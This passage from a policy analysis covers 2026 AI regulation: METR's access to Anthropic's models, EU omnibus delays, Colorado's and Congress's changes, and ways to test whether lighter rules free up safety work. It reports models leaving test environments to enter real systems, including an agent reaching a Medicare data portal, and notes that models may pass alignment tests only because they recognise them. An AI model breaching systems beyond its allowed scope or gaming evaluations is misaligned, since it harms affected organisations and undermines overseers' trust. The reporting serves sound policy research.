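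METR's access has since grown. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in September, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and kept no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

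The wider access produced sharper findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe much of what was redacted, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

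METR now provides roughly the kind of outside check that nuclear operators' risk estimates needed. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant, METR can only publish its opinion.

### What the reporting duties did about the 2026 break-ins

Several developers had to admit in 2026 that models had left their test environments and entered real systems. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in addition to Anthropic's four. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten test runs. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

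Much of this probably fell outside the duties in the table. California's definition covers stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody was reported hurt in the break-ins, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. New York's act wasn't yet in force. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A simulated test that reaches the internet by accident doesn't clearly fit either category.

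Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others that found the same gaps in California's act and the EU's. Neither act requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. A rule for combining incidents would cover, for example, four break-ins caused by the same faulty set-up.

A reporting deadline also doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months later. A duty to keep test records and search them would have done more than a shorter deadline. California's reports go to the state's emergency office, so even if an incident were reportable, the developer wouldn't have to tell the organisation whose system its model entered.

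The disclosures had some effect anyway. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by its four cases. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) to improve safety. The September accord then included a request that companies make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. These responses followed the incidents and the publicity, and the reporting laws seem to have contributed little.

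### Is the burden to blame?

There is little evidence that safety documents got worse as regulatory duties arrived, as we would expect if heavy regulation weakened them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first report of its kind, written as practice for the company's own policy, two months before California's act applied. The August 2026 report was far more elaborate. According to METR, its main weakness was that it couldn't rule out misalignment, and dropping the duty to send summaries to California wouldn't have fixed that.

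Weak evaluation science is a better explanation. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its own report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR's November study is stronger support, because its researchers had extensive access and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were similarly uncertain. They mainly lacked a reliable test, though more time or fewer forms might have helped them a little.

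Competition explains the redactions, since Anthropic gave rivals as the reason, and it may explain the dropped commitment to pause. It also leaves little time for testing. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI releasing a run of models within weeks of each other in September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, twice as long as that gap. Amodei answers that a company needs to be at the frontier to raise standards for the whole industry, which may be true but is also a reason to keep releasing models quickly.

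Commercial pressure should produce documents that reassure customers and investors. The letter to Congress fits that expectation, but the embarrassing admissions in the August report don't, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

Paperwork could still displace safety work. Few people understand frontier models and regulators see mostly documents, which are two of the conditions under which this happens. The same few researchers may write the risk report, answer METR's questions and design the next tests.

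Money is unlikely to be the constraint. No developer appears to publish what it spends on these duties, in dollars or in hours, so any estimate of their share of revenue is a guess. If compliance took 20 specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Calvin puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion. The largest developers can afford far more than 20 compliance specialists, but they may struggle to find 20 people who could do the work well.

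California's penalties are small by the same standard. Its act allows at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion. If fear of penalties is drawing researchers into paperwork, the effect should be much stronger for the EU's documents than for California's. Separate time records for each law could show whether it is.

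## Does cutting or merging rules lead to more real safety work?

If compliance work crowds out safety work, lighter rules should bring some of the safety work back. The European Union has begun to delay and merge its AI rules, Colorado has replaced its AI act, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state laws. No published study seems to have measured what developers do with the time they save.

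Suppose a change in the law saves a company H hours a year, and the company spends a share g of them on safety. If the old rule also made the company do L hours of useful safety work, which it now drops, the net change in safety work is

gH − L.

The numbers in this example of the X-ray company are invented. Abolishing a report that repeats another one saves 200 hours and removes no safety work. If the engineers spend a quarter of that time on testing, testing rises by 50 hours. Postponing a duty saves 300 hours, but 120 of those hours were spent on bias tests that the company now skips. If the engineers spend a quarter of the 300 hours on other tests, they add back only 75 hours, so safety work falls by 45 hours. The company would have to spend 40% of the saved time on safety work to keep it at its previous level.

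In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) similarly separate measures that mainly remove duplication, such as joint reporting and consistent templates, from amendments that change how core safeguards work, such as limits on people's right to see the data a company holds about them. They advise Parliament to ask for evidence on each major amendment, including who would save how much. Their study relies on documents and expert interviews, so it can help classify a measure but can't show whether developers test more or less once it is adopted.

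### The AI omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two digital "omnibus" bills, the EU's term for bills that amend several laws at once. Only the one on AI has passed. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament adopted it in June 2026, the Council gave final approval on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July.

The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly delays existing duties. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same new dates. The Commission had wanted to link the start to when technical standards became available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for,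 but the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready.

Delaying AI Act requirements doesn't merge any rules, and until December 2027 it lets a company sell hiring software in the EU without the bias checks that the Act would have required. But the delay may prevent some wasted work, because a company that builds its quality system before the standard is published might have to rebuild it.

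Other parts of the law do address duplication. For example, the Commission can limit AI Act duties where product law has similar ones. Lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements under machinery law (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The omnibus also extends the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed extending it from high-risk systems to all AI systems and models. The extension weakens protection for that data but lets more developers test for bias.

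According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the law also adds bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### The wider omnibus and the single portal

The second bill would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for a German digital-rights site, Rudl (2026) objects that their position would still weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training. Parliament has no position yet. In December, the Swedish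 business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group had paused Parliament's talks.

The bill's clearest attempt to remove duplication is a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, for the incident reports that organisations now send to several authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) argues that this would also help security, because the people who write the reports are usually the ones trying to stop the attack. This direct claim that reporting crowds out security work is plausible.

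The savings estimate assumes that a report takes 12 hours of staff time and costs €440, and that the portal would halve both. The last two rows of the table convert the saving into hours and into full-time jobs of 1,920 hours a year.

| | Reports stay at the 2024 level | Companies report every incident |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 1,340 | 188,800 |
| Cost without the portal | €589,600 | €83.1 million |
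| Saving with the portal | €294,800 | €41.5 million |
| Hours saved | 8,040 | 1.13 million |
| Full-time jobs | About 4 | About 590 |

The Commission uses the €41.5 million when it describes the portal's benefits. That figure relies on an incident count from a survey by Cloudflare, a company that sells protection against attacks. A bigger problem is that companies report few of these incidents today. If the portal led them to report every one, their costs would rise from about €0.6 million to €41.5 million. The saving exists only if companies would otherwise report every incident through the old channels. Fuller reporting might well improve security, because authorities would learn about more attacks, but incident teams would spend more time on forms than they do now.

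The estimate leaves out data breaches under the GDPR, so the true saving could be larger. But the portal wouldn't give the laws common definitions. A company would still have to decide, law by law, whether an event counts as a reportable incident, and this may take longer than filling in the form. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report doubts about this and about the portal's staffing. On its campaign page, *Digital Omnibus*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks for common deadlines, definitions and thresholds as well as a single platform. The AI Act isn't among the laws in the Commission's calculation, so an AI incident would apparently still need its own report.

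Companies have also asked for mutual recognition, under which one country's authority accepts a certificate issued by another's. At a 2025 meeting on cybersecurity rules, several suggested an "evidence package" that a company would compile once and share with every national authority. Mutual recognition gives up some of the backup that overlapping checks provide, unless the second authority would only have read the same file again. Authorities could keep some of that backup by accepting each other's files but running their own tests on a random sample of products.

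### Colorado and Congress

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026. The old act would have made companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies using such systems would also have had to run risk programmes and write impact assessments. The new act drops these duties. From January 2027 it mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer a way to challenge them.

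Colorado is a poor test of whether less paperwork means more safety work because the state removed the impact assessments together with the duty of care, which would have given companies a reason to do work that no official ever sees. If companies now test less, researchers won't know which change was responsible. The old act also never took effect, so its repeal could only free time that companies were spending on preparing for it.

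Congress could change much more. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development but require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. Neither California's nor New York's frontier act requires an audit, so these developers might write fewer documents but undergo more checks. House Democrats, unions and consumer groups opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little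 about the dangers of advanced AI.

A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the different state laws to stay in place for now after the Democrats' midterm victory, though the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.

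### Sorting the measures

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Less duplication or less protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | In force | Less protection until the new dates |
| Limits on AI Act duties where product law is similar | In force; details to follow | Less duplication, if product law really protects people equally well |
| AI in machinery left to machinery law | In force | Either, depending on the requirements the Commission adds |
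| Weaker duty to train staff in AI | In force | Slightly less protection |
| Wider use of sensitive data for bias tests | In force | Less privacy, but more safety work becomes possible |
| Single portal for incident reports | Under negotiation | Less duplication |
| Limits on people's requests to see their data | Proposed by the Commission | Less protection |
| Easier use of personal data to train AI | Under negotiation | Less protection |
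| Colorado's new act | Passed | Mostly less protection |
| Federal override of state laws | Drafts | Less duplication where federal duties are as strict; less protection elsewhere |

Only a few entries simply remove duplication. Similarly, Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* finds a few genuine simplifications in the data bill and a larger number of provisions that would work against the bill's aims.

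### Where the €5 billion comes from

The Commission expects its digital package to save businesses about €5 billion by 2029. The largest recurring saving, €820 million a year, would come from removing cookie banners on roughly half of European websites. Changes to the AI Act would save €297–433 million a year, and the portal and two smaller data measures would add at most €67 million. Lighter rules on cloud contracts would bring a one-time saving of about €1 billion. Together, three years of the recurring savings and the one-time saving come to roughly €4.5–5 billion, close to the announced total. The timetable depends on adoption by early 2027, which now looks unlikely for everything except the AI changes.

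About two-thirds of the recurring savings therefore come from cookie banners, which have little to do with AI safety. The AI savings come from these calculations:

| Proposed change to the AI Act | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until standards exist | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| End companies' duty to train staff in AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
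| Simpler documents for slightly larger companies | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration for systems that claim an exemption | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| Move some supervision to the EU level | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million |

The 34% is the estimated increase in compliance costs without standards, based on a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance. Of those that answered, 20% expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13% by 50–80% and 27% by 20–50%, while the remaining 40% gave no figure. Taking the middle of each range, counting the top group as 80% and counting companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase gives the same average. Excluding the companies that gave no figure would raise it to about 57%. The saving lasts only as long as standards are missing, although the Commission lists it as recurring.

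The staff-training item makes up at least half of the total, but lawmakers kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies will probably save less. This training is also more than administration. A hospital that stops teaching radiologists what the X-ray software tends to miss will save money at some risk to patients. (The AI Act still requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems.)

None of these figures includes a safety outcome, such as faults that companies no longer find or injuries that no longer happen. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (March 2026) criticised the Commission for adding up savings without weighing them against costs, although the Commission's own guidance is to check whether savings reduce a rule's benefits. In its best example, removing the registration requirement would save a company €100, but authorities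 would lose their list of companies that had decided the high-risk rules didn't apply to them.

The Commission argues that its amendments are technical and keep the same level of protection, so they involve little trade-off. That is reasonable for the portal, but a 16-month delay reduces protection unless the duties would have protected nobody in that time.

### Announced and actual deregulation

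Announced relief may also never reach companies. Counts in *The Deregulation Deception* (2021), by Cary Coglianese, Natasha Sarin and Stuart Shapiro, show that the first Trump administration had cut very little. The administration said it had removed several rules for each one it added, but it counted deregulatory actions of any size against only significant new rules. The three scholars also found that the economy before the pandemic had mostly followed trends that began years earlier.

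European companies have similar complaints. In Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, firms called the EU's simplification drive too slow, too costly and too complicated (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

A study of cutting or merging rules should measure each company's compliance hours as well as its safety work. If the hours didn't fall, unchanged safety work wouldn't show whether compliance had been crowding it out.

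### A test of whether relief improves safety

A researcher could compare companies that got relief with similar companies that didn't, before and after the change. If A is the average result for companies with relief, B the average for the others, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after, the estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

Suppose companies given relief from some rules used to take 40 days to fix a serious fault and now take 34, while the others went from 42 days to 39. The first group improved by six days and the second by three, so relief accounts for at most three of the first group's six days. That group would probably have improved by the other three anyway, for example because AI tools got better at repairing code.

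Researchers could make one such comparison using the AI Act's new dates. Between 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, makers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have the new duties, while makers of AI in regulated products won't. The groups also differ in other ways, since device makers already have to follow device law. Researchers should therefore first check that the two groups' results moved in parallel for a year or two before December 2027.

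Designs already on the market are exempt until they change significantly, so the researcher could also compare an exempt product with a newer, non-exempt one from the same company. But companies can choose when to launch, and may rush their least-tested products out before the deadline.

The outcomes need to be hard to fake, which rules out counts of pages, policies or tests. Three candidates are better:

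- *Time to fix known faults.* The clock should start when someone outside the company reports the fault, because the company could otherwise delay writing it down. Faults that remain open must stay in the data. Otherwise a company that fixes ten easy faults in a week and ignores the two worst will look fast.
- *Share of test findings that change a release.* Researchers can check test records against the software that the company actually released. The X-ray company that retrained its software after the bias test would score higher than the rival that filed the result. Testers could inflate the share by recording only problems that engineers had already agreed to fix, so the number of findings matters too.
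- *Incidents per unit of use.* For X-ray software this could be missed collapsed lungs per 10,000 scans, which hospitals can count from patients' later scans. Dividing by use is necessary because a product with twice as many patients will have about twice as many incidents even if it's equally safe.

### What could mislead the researcher

Companies start preparing for a rule before it applies. The AI omnibus came into force six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply, and by then a careful company had probably done most of the work. The delay would have saved it little effort, and its "before" period would already include the effects of the rules. Other companies may have stopped preparing as soon as the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The baseline should therefore begin well before that month.

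The number of incidents companies report also depends on how strict the reporting duty is. Suppose an industry has 100 incidents every year, and companies report 80 of them under a strict duty but only 50 after lawmakers relax it. The official count falls by 38%, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. The single portal could cause the opposite error, because easier reporting would raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

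Finally, lawmakers often act after accidents. If an industry that usually has 10 serious incidents a year happens to have 20, legislators may pass a new law. When the count returns to 10 the next year, the law appears to have halved the danger. Lawmakers are more likely to relax rules after a quiet period, so incidents may rise afterwards by chance alone. A comparison group helps only if its incident count was unusually high or low beforehand in the same way.

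### How many companies the test needs

A useful rule of thumb for the number of companies in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread between companies. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The middle column assumes that fixing times have a standard deviation of 20 days.

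| Effect (d) | Difference in fixing time | Companies in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 days | 64 |
| 0.3 | 6 days | 178 |
| 0.2 | 4 days | 400 |

An effect of half a standard deviation would be impressive, but detecting it takes 128 companies in total, far more than the number of frontier developers. With six developers, three in each group, the smallest detectable effect is about 2.3 standard deviations, or 46 days. If the average fault takes 40 days to fix, even fixing every fault instantly wouldn't make a large enough difference to detect.

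The test is feasible for ordinary high-risk AI. According to the Commission's working document, up to 7,425 companies might provide such systems. If one in five agreed to take part, the researcher would have to ask 640 of them to get 128 participants.

Measuring each company twice can reduce the number further. If ρ is the correlation between a company's results before and after, the formula for comparing changes becomes

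n ≈ 32(1 − ρ) / d².

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation requires 26 companies in each group if the correlation is 0.8, but 103 if it is 0.2. At the lower correlation, each company's results vary so much that the earlier measurement mostly adds noise.

### What to do with only a few developers

Product-level data give researchers more observations from the same developers. Six developers with 50 releases each have 300 releases, but releases from one company resemble each other because the same people and procedures produce them. If k is the number of releases per company and c the correlation between them, the releases are worth only

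300 / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 19. It is better to compare products within one developer, some covered by a duty and some exempt, because the developer's general habits then affect both.

Researchers would use staff time records to measure g, the share of saved time that goes into safety. A developer could log its specialists' hours as testing, fixing, writing documents or answering authorities, starting several months before a duty ends. If the duty took 200 hours and testing and fixing rise by 150 hours after it ends, most of the saved time went into safety. If the saved hours go to a new product launch instead, something other than the paperwork was keeping the specialists from testing. People can mislabel their hours, so researchers should check the logs against records of code changes and test runs.

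Case studies can track what happened at companies after a single form was abolished. In The Regulatory Review, Shapiro asks for more case studies of how individual businesses comply, because nearly all work on cumulative burden is quantitative. A researcher would ask who used to fill in the form, what that person does now, and whether anyone in the company had ever used the form to find a fault. Case studies can't measure the average effect across the industry, but if consultants filled in the form at most of the companies studied, abolishing it can't have freed much of the engineers' time.

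ENISA could use the single portal to test whether incident teams that spend six fewer hours on forms contain attacks sooner. It could give early access to half of a group of volunteers, chosen by lottery, and compare the two halves. Nobody would lose protection, since both halves would still report every incident the law requires. If such an experiment had covered all 1,340 incidents in the 2024 figures, it could have detected an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, provided that few of the incidents came from the same organisations.
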